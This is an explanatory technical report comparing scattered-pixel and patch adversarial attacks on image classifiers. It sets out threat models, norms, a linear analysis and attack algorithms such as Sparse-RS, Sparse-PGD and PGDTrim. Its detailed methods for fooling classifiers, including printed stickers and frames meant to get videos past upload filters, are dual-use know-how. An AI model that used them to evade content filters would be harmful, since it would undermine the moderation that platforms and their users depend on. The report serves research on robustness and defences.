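# Adversarial patches and scattered few-pixel attacks: how the shape of a localized perturbation changes the threat

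## What are patch attacks and scattered-pixel attacks?

Patch attacks and scattered-pixel attacks both make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a small part of a picture. In a patch attack, the changed pixels form one connected region, like a sticker on a road sign. In a scattered-pixel attack, they can lie anywhere and tend to look like oddly coloured dots. Both leave the rest of the image unchanged, unlike the better-known attacks that alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Scattered-pixel attacks grew out of research that focused mostly on how classifiers behave, while patch attacks came from a separate line of research that focused mostly on what an attacker could do in front of a camera.

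### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers (its colour channels) for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. An image classifier takes the whole grid as input, computes a score for each label it has learned, and predicts the label with the highest score. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which compute the scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, using weights set during training.

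The experiments repeatedly use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten labels, such as dog, ship and truck. ImageNet has photographs of many sizes and 1,000 labels. Experimenters resize and crop each photograph, often to 224 by 224 pixels, before giving it to the classifier. Pixel counts for ImageNet refer to this preprocessed image, which has 50,176 pixels at that size.

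An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still see what it shows. Judging how easy such images are to make requires first defining a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a specific label the attacker chose beforehand. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each score would change if a given input number changed slightly. A black-box attacker has only the outputs. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists five levels of attacker knowledge,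 from full access to the network and its training data down to a collection of inputs and outputs. In work on few-pixel attacks, "black-box" usually means that the attacker sees the score for every label, not just the winning label.

Attacks also differ in how many images they have to work on. An image-specific attack is made for one image, while a universal attack is a single pattern that works on many. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist, and the ones they found were very faint. Universality matters a lot for printed stickers, because the attacker prints the sticker before the photograph is taken.

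### Where to change the image, and to what

What the attacker may change splits into two parts for every localized attack: a mask, which says which pixels change, and the values that go there. In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

where x is the original, m is the mask (1 at each pixel that changes, 0 elsewhere), v holds the new colours, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote their patches this way. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, use a close relative for scattered pixels, a binary mask times an array of magnitudes. The colours are normally free to take any valid value, so the shape of an attack is a matter of which masks the threat model allows.

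Take a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, with its 1,024 pixels, and an attacker who may change 16 of them, about 1.6%.

Under the **scattered-pixel limit**, any 16 will do. The number 16 is the L0 budget, usually written k, after the L0 "norm", which counts entries that are not zero. For a colour image Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write the condition on an altered image y as

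Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ] ≤ k

with i running over pixels and j over the three channels. The bracket is 1 where a number differs from the original and 0 where it does not, and the maximum makes a pixel count once however many of its channels change. Many attacks count channels instead, a habit that Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, criticise as a poor fit for images. The difference is not small: 16 channels buy only five fully recoloured pixels. When Croce and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network called VGG, a budget of 50 pixels left it wrong on 98.2% of images, and a budget of 50 channels on 92.8%.

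Under the **patch limit**, the 16 pixels must form one block, such as a 4 by 4 square. The attacker can give those pixels any colors and, in most versions, chooses where the block goes. Any such patch is also allowed as a scattered-pixel attack with the same budget.

The **frame limit** allows changes only in a band of fixed width along the border, so the attacker chooses the colours but not the location. This exceeds our attacker's pixel budget, because even a band one pixel wide takes 124 pixels of the small picture, or 12%. On a 224 by 224 image, the same band is only 1.8% of the total. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) proposed the attack with a view to someone who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past the filter without spoiling the film. The main version adds a border around the picture. In a variant that overwrites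 the outermost pixels instead, one universal frame cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.13% to 43.78% at a width of one pixel, and to 3.2% at a width of two.

The **group-sparse limit** counts groups of pixels. If the dog picture is divided into 256 tiles of 2 by 2 pixels and the attacker may change four of them, the attacker can again change 16 pixels, now in four small clumps. Groups can also be rows or columns, and Zhong and Liu's method accepts any pattern, including hearts and letters. Zhong and Liu measure an attack by the smallest number of groups that covers all its changed pixels. If every group is a single pixel, this is the scattered-pixel limit. If the groups are all the possible 4 by 4 squares and the attacker may use one, it is the patch limit. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea and defined the groups by sliding a square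 window across the image, so they overlap whenever the window moves by less than its own width. Its attack adds a penalty for changing groups instead of setting a fixed budget. It also caps how much each pixel's value may change, so its changes are milder than free repainting.

### Faint changes everywhere

The best-known attacks work under a different limit, called L∞, which caps the change to each channel of each pixel. A common cap is 8 steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. An attack may then change all 1,024 pixels of the dog picture, but only slightly. A scattered-pixel attack changes only a few pixels, with no cap on how much each one changes. In the one-pixel attacks described below, the chosen pixel changed by 123 to 145 steps per channel on average on CIFAR-10 images.

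Such a pixel is often visible, and so is a patch. Croce and Hein nevertheless consider changes to a few pixels more realistic than faint changes to every pixel. They treat the L0 limit as a test of what happens when pixels fail, or when there is a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen. The L0 limit suits failed pixels, but the patch limit describes the sticker better because a sticker is a connected region. Xu and colleagues objected that changing all pixels and changing a few pixels drastically can both produce visible noise, and they proposed group sparsity as a compromise.

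### Counting successes

Two easily confused measures are in common use. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works, usually counting only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 720 of those, the success rate is 80%, the robust accuracy is 18% and the robust error is 82%.

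Robust accuracy depends on which attack the tester runs, so a better attack could lower it. Only a proof, called a certificate, can guarantee that no attack within the stated limit will change the prediction on a given image.

Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 results show that training against faint changes gives little protection against scattered ones. When an attacker could change any 20 pixels, the accuracy of a network without defences fell from 93.9% to 0.0%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images generated along the way, helped little when those images contained only faint changes of up to 8 steps. Four networks trained this way kept between 5.3% and 6.7% accuracy, while the best network trained against scattered pixels kept 61.7%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network that is weak against the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks,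 and vice versa.

### The scattered-pixel line

Papernot and colleagues wanted to know which inputs a network's answer depends on. Their method computes how each pixel affects each label's score, then builds a "saliency map" of the pixels whose change would raise the target label's score and lower the others. It changes the two most useful pixels, recomputes the map and repeats. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they could make the network classify a digit as any other digit they chose 97.1% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. They also asked how little an attacker needs to know, which images are vulnerable, and what people notice.

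Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of changed pixels to one. They hoped that so small an edit would be hard to see, and they were also interested in the geometry. If an image is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, earlier attacks searched a small ball around that point, while a one-pixel attack can move any distance along a single axis.

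The attack needs the scores but no gradients. It uses differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate consists of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and runs for at most 100 rounds. Each round produces 400 children, each made by combining three existing candidates. A child replaces its parent if it moves the scores further in the attacker's direction.

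The paper became famous for showing that changing one pixel fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 63.5% to 72.9% of images. Those rates deserve some suspicion because they include images the networks already got wrong and come from a version of the test set prepared for the competition site Kaggle, which contains blurred and rotated images and some with stray bad pixels. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, the success rate was 22.6% to 35.2%. On ImageNet, changing one pixel worked on about 16% of 150 images against AlexNet, an early network.

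Changing random pixels to random colours fooled two of the three networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of the Kaggle images, so sensitive pixels were common for those two. On the third network, random changes succeeded on only 15.6% of images, while the evolutionary search reached 63.5%. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the search's success rate on one network from 68.7% to 86.5%.

These networks are old, and attacks have improved since. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) looked for a method efficient enough for large images. The 50-pixel ImageNet attack of Croce and colleagues changes about 0.1% of the picture, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, and leaves hardly any images correctly labelled.

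### The patch line

The other line began with people who could not edit the digital image at all. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, asked whether someone could fool a face-recognition system by wearing something ordinary. Faint changes across a whole face worked on a computer, but they averaged 1.7 per pixel, against an average error of 22.9 from printing and scanning. So the researchers gave up on faintness and printed bold patterns on the front of a pair of glasses, covering about 6.5% of the face image. (Despite the word "frames", this is a patch in the shape of glasses and not a frame attack.)

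Three of the authors wore the glasses to attack networks trained to recognize either ten or 143 people. In untargeted attacks, which they called "dodging", the glasses worked in 80% to 100% of photographs, although the 80% case needed a larger pair. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) asked what an attacker who does not care about being noticed can do. They trained one pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work wherever it was placed. In their demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker is placed beside the banana, the network labels the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

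Karmon and colleagues also used a visible patch, but to study classifiers' blind spots rather than to print it. Their patch was a 42 by 42 square, covering about 2% of the image and placed away from the main object. Some of their highest success rates come from patches with pixel values outside the range of real colours. With valid colours, a universal patch produced the chosen label 74.1% of the time. They also disputed Brown and colleagues' suggestion that a patch works by being far more conspicuous to the network than any real object. When they computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right label, they found that much of the correction lay outside the patch, in some cases nearly all of it.

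Brown and colleagues reported that their patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work 90% of the time, which is a hundred times the share of one CIFAR-10 pixel. They explained that such a gap is to be expected because their patch had to produce one chosen label on any picture and at any position, while the one-pixel attack could run a new search for each picture and accept any wrong label. The hundredfold difference is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of shape.

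## How much does contiguity restrict an attacker in principle?

A fair test of shape compares two attackers who differ only in whether they must keep the changed pixels together. Both face the same classifier and image, have the same goal and knowledge, and can change the same number of pixels to any valid colour. The attacker who can scatter pixels is at least as strong, because they can also make any change the other attacker can, but this argument doesn't show how much stronger they are.

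### Containment

Levine and Feizi note in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) that an attacker who can change any m² pixels can also choose an m by m patch. The best scattered attack is therefore at least as strong as the best patch with the same number of pixels.

Every 5 by 5 patch is a set of 25 pixels, so if no change to any 25 pixels can alter the label of an image, no 5 by 5 patch can either. A classifier's true robust accuracy against 25 scattered pixels therefore can't be higher than its true robust accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch, though the two may be equal. The same is true for targeted attacks, and for universal attacks if the patch sits in the same place on every image. This argument doesn't cover a patch that has to work wherever it is placed, because that is a different task.

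An attacker who can change a fixed number of pixels anywhere in a picture can reproduce any patch of that many pixels, but a patch of that size cannot reproduce every scattered attack. If an attacker changes two pixels in opposite corners, for example, the only square patch that covers both is the whole picture. How large a patch must be to be as effective as a given number of freely placed pixels depends on the classifier.

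In principle, freely placed pixels can do at least as much damage as patches covering the same number of pixels, but published measurements sometimes show the opposite. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, found patches more effective than freely placed pixels on one convolutional model. In Zhong and Liu's tests, the network that kept 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels kept only 46.7% against two 3 by 3 patches, which change at most 18 pixels. Those two patches are themselves a permitted 20-pixel attack, so the network's true accuracy against 20 scattered pixels is at most 46.7%, and the search for scattered pixels missed some successful attacks.

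Such misses are possible because the smallest successful change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking whether the success rate ever falls when the attacker may change more. If it does, the attack is probably flawed. The check also applies when going from a patch to the same number of free pixels, because this lets the attacker do more.

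Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful change that any of them finds. If a tester adds patch attacks to the pool for scattered pixels, which takes little extra work, the results can no longer contradict containment. But if the patch search is weak, the measured gap between the shapes will still be too large, and the error won't be visible in the results.

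### The group L0 norm

Containment extends to rows, tiles and several small patches at once. To see how, it helps to have one measure for all of them, and Zhong and Liu's count of covering groups, called the group L0 norm, serves the purpose. Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original, supp(δ) for the set of changed pixels, and G₁, …, G_N for the groups of pixels that the threat model defines in advance. In symbols, the norm is

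Ω₀(δ) = min |J| such that supp(δ) ⊆ ⋃_{j∈J} G_j

Here J is a selection of groups and |J| is the number of groups in it.

Suppose an attack changes the four corner pixels of a 5 by 5 square. If every pixel is its own group, the norm is 4, the ordinary L0 count. If the groups are the rows of the image, the norm is 2. If the groups are all the 5 by 5 squares, the norm is 1, so the attack counts as a single patch even though 21 of the 25 pixels inside are unchanged. If the groups are all the 3 by 3 squares, the norm is 4, because no 3 by 3 square can contain two of the changed pixels. A frame attack can be described the same way, with the border band as the only group.

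An attacker who may change q groups of at most g pixels each can change at most qg pixels, so every such attack is also a scattered-pixel attack with a budget of qg, whatever shape the groups have. But an attack allowed under one group limit may not be allowed under another. For example, suppose the attacker may change four tiles in a fixed grid of 2 by 2 pixel tiles. A 4 by 4 patch that lines up with the grid fills exactly four tiles, but the same patch moved one pixel down and one to the right touches nine tiles, which exceeds the limit.

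When groups overlap, it is hard in general to find the smallest number that cover a perturbation, which is the norm. Zhong and Liu's attack instead counts the groups it has selected, which can overstate the norm. For fewer than five 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10 images, the true norm was on average more than 95% of that count.

### Counting the masks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, give the number of positions for an n by n patch on an m by m image as (m − n + 1)². A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 28² = 784 positions. An attacker who may place 25 pixels anywhere among 1,024 has

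1,024! / (25! × 999!) ≈ 9 × 10⁴⁹

choices, or about 10⁵⁰. On a 224 by 224 image the patch has 48,400 positions, and the 25 free pixels have about 2 × 10⁹² placements. Much smaller budgets already give large numbers. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, count about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels on a 28 by 28 image.

Once the mask is fixed, both attackers choose 75 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the three channels in 25 pixels. The allowed images for one mask form a 75-dimensional box. The patch limit allows any image in any of 784 such boxes, and the scattered limit allows any image in any of about 10⁵⁰. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, describe the scattered limit as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels. The union is not convex, meaning that the average of two allowed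 images may not be allowed. If two images differ from the original at completely different sets of 25 pixels, their average differs from it at 50.

A patch attacker can try every position on a small image, but a scattered-pixel attacker has too many placements to try them all and is therefore more likely to miss the best attack. The number of placements is only weak evidence of how much stronger the best scattered attack is, because most of the 10⁵⁰ placements might be useless, or the best one might be a square.

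### A linear example

A classifier simple enough to solve exactly shows both possibilities. It takes a picture with 1,024 pixels and one channel, and computes a single score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

The label is "dog" if the score is positive and "not dog" otherwise. The attacker has a picture with a positive score and wants to lower that score. If each pixel can change by one unit in whichever direction lowers the score, changing pixel i lowers it by |wᵢ|, the absolute value of the pixel's weight, regardless of what happens to the other pixels.

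The attacker can now find the best scattered attack without a search, by sorting the pixels by |wᵢ| and changing the top 25. To find the best patch, the attacker adds up |wᵢ| inside each of the 784 squares and picks the square with the largest total. No square's total can exceed that of the top 25 pixels, because each square is itself a set of 25 pixels that the scattered attack could have used.

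(Real pixels have less room. A pixel at brightness 0.9 can go down by 0.9 but up by only 0.1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that sorting still gives the exact answer if each weight is first multiplied by the room its pixel has in the harmful direction. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, build the same allowance into each step of an attack on real networks.)

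If the 1,024 weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average size of a weight is about 0.8, so 25 pixels chosen at random lower the score by about 20, whether or not they touch. The best 25 pixels anywhere in the image have weights that exceed about 2.25 in size and average 2.6, and they lower the score by about 65. The best 5 by 5 patch lowers it by only about 29. A patch that covers one very large weight must also cover 24 nearby pixels, and because the weights are independent, theirs tend to be no larger than average.

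The scattered attacker has about 10⁴⁷ times as many masks to choose from but gets only a little over twice the effect. To match that effect, the patch has to grow to between 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 pixels. A 9 by 9 patch has 81 pixels at about 0.8 each, so it averages about 65 wherever the attacker puts it. An 8 by 8 patch averages 51 but comes close to 65 at its best position. Contiguity alone therefore means this attacker needs roughly 2.6 to 3.2 times as many pixels.

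At a starting score of 15 both attackers succeed, and at 80 both fail. Contiguity changes the outcome only for pictures that start between about 29 and 65, where the scattered attacker succeeds and the patch attacker fails. The gap in robust accuracy therefore depends on how many pictures start in that range.

Now suppose the classifier is still linear, but neighbouring pixels share weights. We divide the picture into 36 blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, draw one weight for each block, and set the weights in the two leftover rows and columns to zero. The 25 pixels with the largest weights then form a block, so the best patch covers the same pixels that the best scattered attack changes, and the gap between the two attacks disappears.

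| Average drop in the score from changing 25 pixels | Independent weights | Weights constant within 5 by 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels chosen blindly | 20 | 18 |
| Best 5 by 5 patch | 29 | 60 |
| Best 25 free pixels | 65 | 60 |

Almost all of the narrowing in the gap comes from the patch becoming more effective. The free pixels lose little, because large weights are about as common as before and have only moved next to each other. Only the sizes of the weights need to cluster. Their signs can differ from pixel to pixel inside a block, because the attacker moves each pixel in its own harmful direction.

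The gap can also be much wider than in the random case. If 25 equal weights lie on a grid with six pixels between neighbors, and all other weights are zero, a 5 by 5 patch covers at most one of them, so 25 scattered pixels can do 25 times as much damage. This is the largest possible gap for 25 pixels, because a patch can always cover the most important pixel, which accounts for at least a twenty-fifth of the damage from the best scattered attack. For a linear score, then, requiring k pixels to form a patch divides the maximum damage by a factor between 1 and k, depending on how the important pixels are arranged. Chiang and colleagues call the scattered attack "much stronger" than the patch. It must be at least as strong, since a scattered attack may also choose the pixels in a patch, but only measurements on particular classifiers can show that it is much stronger.

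### What the example leaves out

In a real network, the gradient at a pixel takes the place of the weight, and neighbouring gradients are unlikely to be independent. Many image networks begin with a convolution, which applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. With a 3 by 3 filter, each output depends on one 3 by 3 window of pixels. Changing 25 pixels placed far apart alters one pixel in each of 225 windows. Changing a 5 by 5 patch away from the border alters only 49 windows, but it changes every pixel in nine of them.

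*Square Attack* (2019) argues that square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks. An attacker who doesn't know a first-layer filter should fill the filter's whole window to change one of its outputs as much as possible, and for a given area a square contains the most whole windows. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an attack that changed square regions one after another needed 153 queries to the network on average, while a version that changed the same number of randomly placed pixels at each step needed 401. This is good evidence that squares speed up a search, but weaker evidence about small patches, because the test used the L∞ limit, where changes are faint and may end up covering the picture, and because both versions eventually fooled the network every time.

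Real networks are also non-linear, so the effects of separate pixels do not add up. Changing one pixel can make another matter more, or not at all. An attacker who computes the gradients once and takes the 25 largest may therefore miss the best set, which can no longer be found by sorting. The top-k sum is still useful in proofs. Deng and colleagues bound the network between linear functions, apply the sum to those, and split the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Non-linearity could favour either shape, since pixels might reinforce each other more when they are close together or when they are spread out.

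Finally, the linear classifier does not capture how a patch can hide an object. A large enough square can cover the dog's head, while the same number of scattered pixels leaves most of it visible. Chiang and colleagues let the attacker place a patch over the main object, but expect a classifier to label the image correctly only if the patch hides little of that object. If it hides more, a person might not recognise the dog either, so a wrong label would no longer show a weakness in the classifier.

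## How are attacks of each shape computed?

The main difficulty in computing a scattered-pixel attack is choosing which pixels to change, whereas for a patch it is choosing the colours.

Part of the reason is the number of options. Suppose the attacker uses only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. On a 224 by 224 image, 50 scattered pixels can be placed in roughly 10¹⁷⁰ ways and coloured in roughly 10⁴⁵ ways. A 20 by 20 patch has only 42,025 possible positions, but roughly 10³⁶¹ colourings.

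Gradients also help more with choosing colours than with choosing positions. Attacks that use gradients try to raise the network's loss, which measures how badly the network does on the true label. The gradient shows which slight changes to a pixel's colour would raise the loss. But a pixel is either in the mask or out of it, and the attacker will completely recolour any pixel added to the mask. The gradient at an untouched pixel only shows the effect of a slight change there.

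Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) ran into this problem in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* when they tried to speed up adversarial training by computing each scattered-pixel attack in a single gradient step. The networks learned to resist only those weak attacks. The researchers traced this failure to badly chosen pixel positions, and also found that the loss is more "craggy" under the scattered-pixel limit than under limits that keep changes faint, which makes it harder to climb in small steps.

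A 20 by 20 patch that shifts by one pixel still covers 380 of the 400 pixels it covered before, so an attacker can often improve the patch's position by trying small moves.

### Random search

Sparse-RS, the method of Croce and colleagues, needs no gradients. At each step, it makes a random change to the best altered image found so far and runs the network on the result, which counts as one query. In an untargeted attack, it then computes the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. It keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative.

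For scattered pixels, the search starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. At each step, it restores some of them to their original colours and gives random extreme colours to the same number of new pixels. The rest of the k pixels keep their current colours, so the method never fine-tunes a colour and searches almost entirely over which pixels to change.

The number of swapped pixels shrinks as the search goes on. With a budget of 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the method swaps about eight pixels at a time during the first 50 steps, and one at a time from step 4,000. Croce and colleagues also tried swapping a constant share of the pixels. Small shares still reached a high success rate but typically took more queries, while large ones failed more often.

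Most images need far fewer than 10,000 queries. Against the ImageNet network VGG, the median was 88 queries when the attack could change 50 pixels and 25 when it could change 150. The mean for 50 pixels was 737, because a minority of images took thousands. Forcing a specific wrong label chosen in advance takes many more queries, with a median of 4,914 for 150 pixels.

It may seem odd that random swaps can cope with 10¹⁷⁰ placements. Croce and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, much like the one in the previous section, whose weights the attacker does not know. Finding the very best k inputs would mean measuring all d weights, at about one query each. An attacker who is content with any k inputs from among the m most damaging ones can swap one input at a time, and on average needs fewer than

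(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

queries. An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 channel values. If the attacker wants k = 150 of them, all from the 10,000 most damaging, the formula gives about 16,000 queries, roughly a tenth of what measuring every weight would take. Real networks aren't linear, so this is an explanation of why the method can work and not a guarantee that it will.

To compute a patch, Sparse-RS first fills it with 1,000 overlapping squares of random sizes and extreme colours, then alternates between updating its colours and its position. A colour update paints one more square inside the patch, and the method keeps it if the margin falls. In a 20 by 20 patch, these squares start at about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels, and towards the end the method changes one colour channel at a time. After every four colour updates, it tries moving the whole patch by a random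 distance. The maximum distance starts at three quarters of the image's width and falls steadily to zero.

When Croce and colleagues gave most of the queries to moves instead of colours, with nine moves for each colour update, the success rate on VGG fell from about 88% to 77%. An even split did almost as well as four colour updates per move, so the method doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

A frame's position is fixed, so the only difficulty is its narrowness. A square inside a frame two pixels wide can be at most 2 by 2, so each update changes at most four pixels. Croce and colleagues therefore use larger squares that can extend beyond the frame. They pick a pixel in the frame as the square's corner and recolour only the part of the square that lies in the frame. This change, a new starting pattern and single-channel updates at the end together raised the success rate of two-pixel-wide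 frames on VGG from 78% to 90%.

The same search can make a universal patch. The attacker adds up the loss over 30 images, with the patch at a random position in each, and draws new images and positions every 10,000 steps. The attacker no longer optimises the position, since the colours have to work wherever the patch lands.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with access to the network's weights can use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then projects it back to the nearest image the threat model allows. The projection is easy for the colours of a patch, because each channel only has to stay between 0 and 1.

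*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) added a simple way to move the patch, in an attack that later papers call LOAP. After each colour step, the attack tries shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and runs the network on each version. It then moves the patch in the direction that raises the loss most, or leaves it in place if no direction raises the loss. A variant that needs less computation tries a single random direction. On CIFAR-10 images, the researchers kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it wouldn't hide the object.

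LOAP can easily get stuck because it only looks at nearby positions, and a better one may be on the other side of the picture. The usual remedy is to restart from several random places. Rao and colleagues' experiments let us compare that remedy with optimising the colours for longer. They attacked networks with 8 by 8 patches that stayed wherever they first landed, running either 1,000 colour steps from each of three starts or 100 steps from each of 30, for a total of 3,000 steps either way. On a network trained against randomly placed patches, the long runs produced an error of 57.2% and the short runs 33.0%, so optimising the colours for longer helped more than trying extra positions. On a network that had only seen random patches pasted onto its training images, the short runs did slightly better, at 99.4% compared with 97.5%, but both attacks nearly always succeeded.

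Scattered pixels are harder for PGD. PGD₀, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then keeps only the changes to the k best pixels. It tends to settle on one set of pixels and stay there. Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to escape from this. Its array of values holds a proposed change for every pixel in the image, and multiplying by the mask leaves only the changes at the k pixels in use. The attack also gives every position a score, which can be any number. Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

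1. Put the k positions with the highest scores in the mask, and apply their proposed changes to the image.
2. Stop if the network gives a wrong label. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move the proposed changes a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping every colour valid.
4. Raise the scores of positions whose proposed changes would raise the loss, and lower the others.
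5. If the mask has stayed the same for three rounds in a row, replace all the scores with random ones.

Step 4 uses an approximate gradient. Keeping the top k pixels has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the scores usually leaves the same pixels on top. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the top-k rule when they compute the gradient and treat each position as partly switched on, to a degree set by its score. The score of a pixel outside the mask can then rise over several rounds until that pixel replaces one in the mask.

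Step 3 has a similar difficulty. Only the k pixels in the mask affect the loss, so a strict update changes only their colours. A pixel that later enters the mask then starts with a random colour, and might drop out again before the attack can improve it. One version of Sparse-PGD uses the strict update anyway, and the other updates the colours of all pixels. Zhong and Liu run both, since each succeeds on some images where the other fails.

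They also measured the effect of each component on a CIFAR-10 network, with attacks that could change 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left the network with 49.4% accuracy. Separating the values from the mask made the attack weaker, leaving 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores brought accuracy down to 33.9%, and randomly restarting the scores brought it down to 18.1%. All of the improvement came from choosing the mask better. The colours mattered little by comparison. With a colour step of 1, which sends every updated channel straight to 0 or 1, the attack left 19.0%, against 18.1% with the best step size. Using only extreme colours, as Sparse-RS does, therefore seems to weaken an attack only slightly.

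To make patches, Sparse-PGD scores patch positions instead of pixels. A 5 by 5 patch fits at 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and each position has its own score. A transposed convolution turns the chosen positions into a mask by placing a 5 by 5 block of ones at each. Where blocks overlap, the method clips the sum to 1. To update the scores, it runs the transposed convolution in reverse, adding up the gradients of the 25 pixels each block would cover, so a position's score rises if those pixels are useful as a group.

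Changing the stamp is all it takes to switch to another group shape, so one program covers every shape that repeats across the image.

The best settings differ sharply between shapes, however. For patches, Zhong and Liu use colour steps a twentieth as large as for scattered pixels, and wait 50 rounds instead of three before they randomise the scores. On a network trained against scattered pixels, the small steps left 26.7% accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch, while the step size that suits scattered pixels left 58.1%. Crude colours that are good enough for 20 separate pixels apparently aren't good enough for a patch. (The two step-size tests used different networks, so the exact numbers aren't comparable.)

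### Starting large and cutting down

Another way to find a good mask is to start with too many pixels and discard them in stages. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin, 2024) does this with a method called PGDTrim, which first runs 100 steps of PGD with every pixel free to change. For a 224 by 224 image and a budget of 224 pixels, it then cuts the mask to 32,768 pixels, halves it repeatedly down to 256, and finally cuts it to 224. After each cut, it optimises the colours of the remaining pixels again.

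To decide which pixels to discard, PGDTrim draws 1,000 random masks of the next size from the pixels still in use, applies each mask to the current perturbation, and records the loss. Without using gradients, it scores each pixel by the average loss over the masks that included it and keeps the pixels with the highest scores.

PGDTrim relies on pixels being useful individually. Suppose two pixels fool the network only in combination. If a cut keeps half of the pixels, about half of the masks that contain one of the pair also contain the other, so both still score well. If the method went from 50,176 pixels to 224 in one cut, fewer than one in 200 of the masks containing one would contain the other, and the pair would probably be lost. PGDTrim reduces this risk by halving the number of pixels at each cut. It also switches off random pixels while it optimises the colours, at the rate the next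 cut will remove them, so that the perturbation doesn't come to depend on pixels about to disappear. Nemcovsky and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure helps if the network responds to tightly linked groups of pixels.

A version for several small patches draws masks made of whole patches. It then picks the patch whose pixels have the highest total score, sets those scores to zero so that overlapping patches don't count the same pixels twice, and picks the next. LOAP and the patch version of Sparse-RS place only one patch at a time.

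All the methods so far work with a fixed budget. An attacker may instead want the smallest change that works, and σ-zero, from Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, searches for that directly. The number of changed inputs has no useful gradient, because an input counts fully however little it changes. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

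with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 to an input adds 0.996 to this sum, nearly a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. While the network still gives the right label, the attack mainly pushes towards a mistake. Once the label is wrong, it only tries to reduce the sum.

Using the smooth count alone produces an image in which every input has changed a little, so the attack also sets changes below a threshold to zero at each step. It raises the threshold slightly when the network is wrong, which removes more changes, and lowers it when the network is right. At the end, it returns the successful image with the fewest changes.

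σ-zero counts colour channels and not pixels, so its results can't be set directly beside pixel budgets. Nothing in the method encourages the changes to lie next to each other.

### Costs and failures

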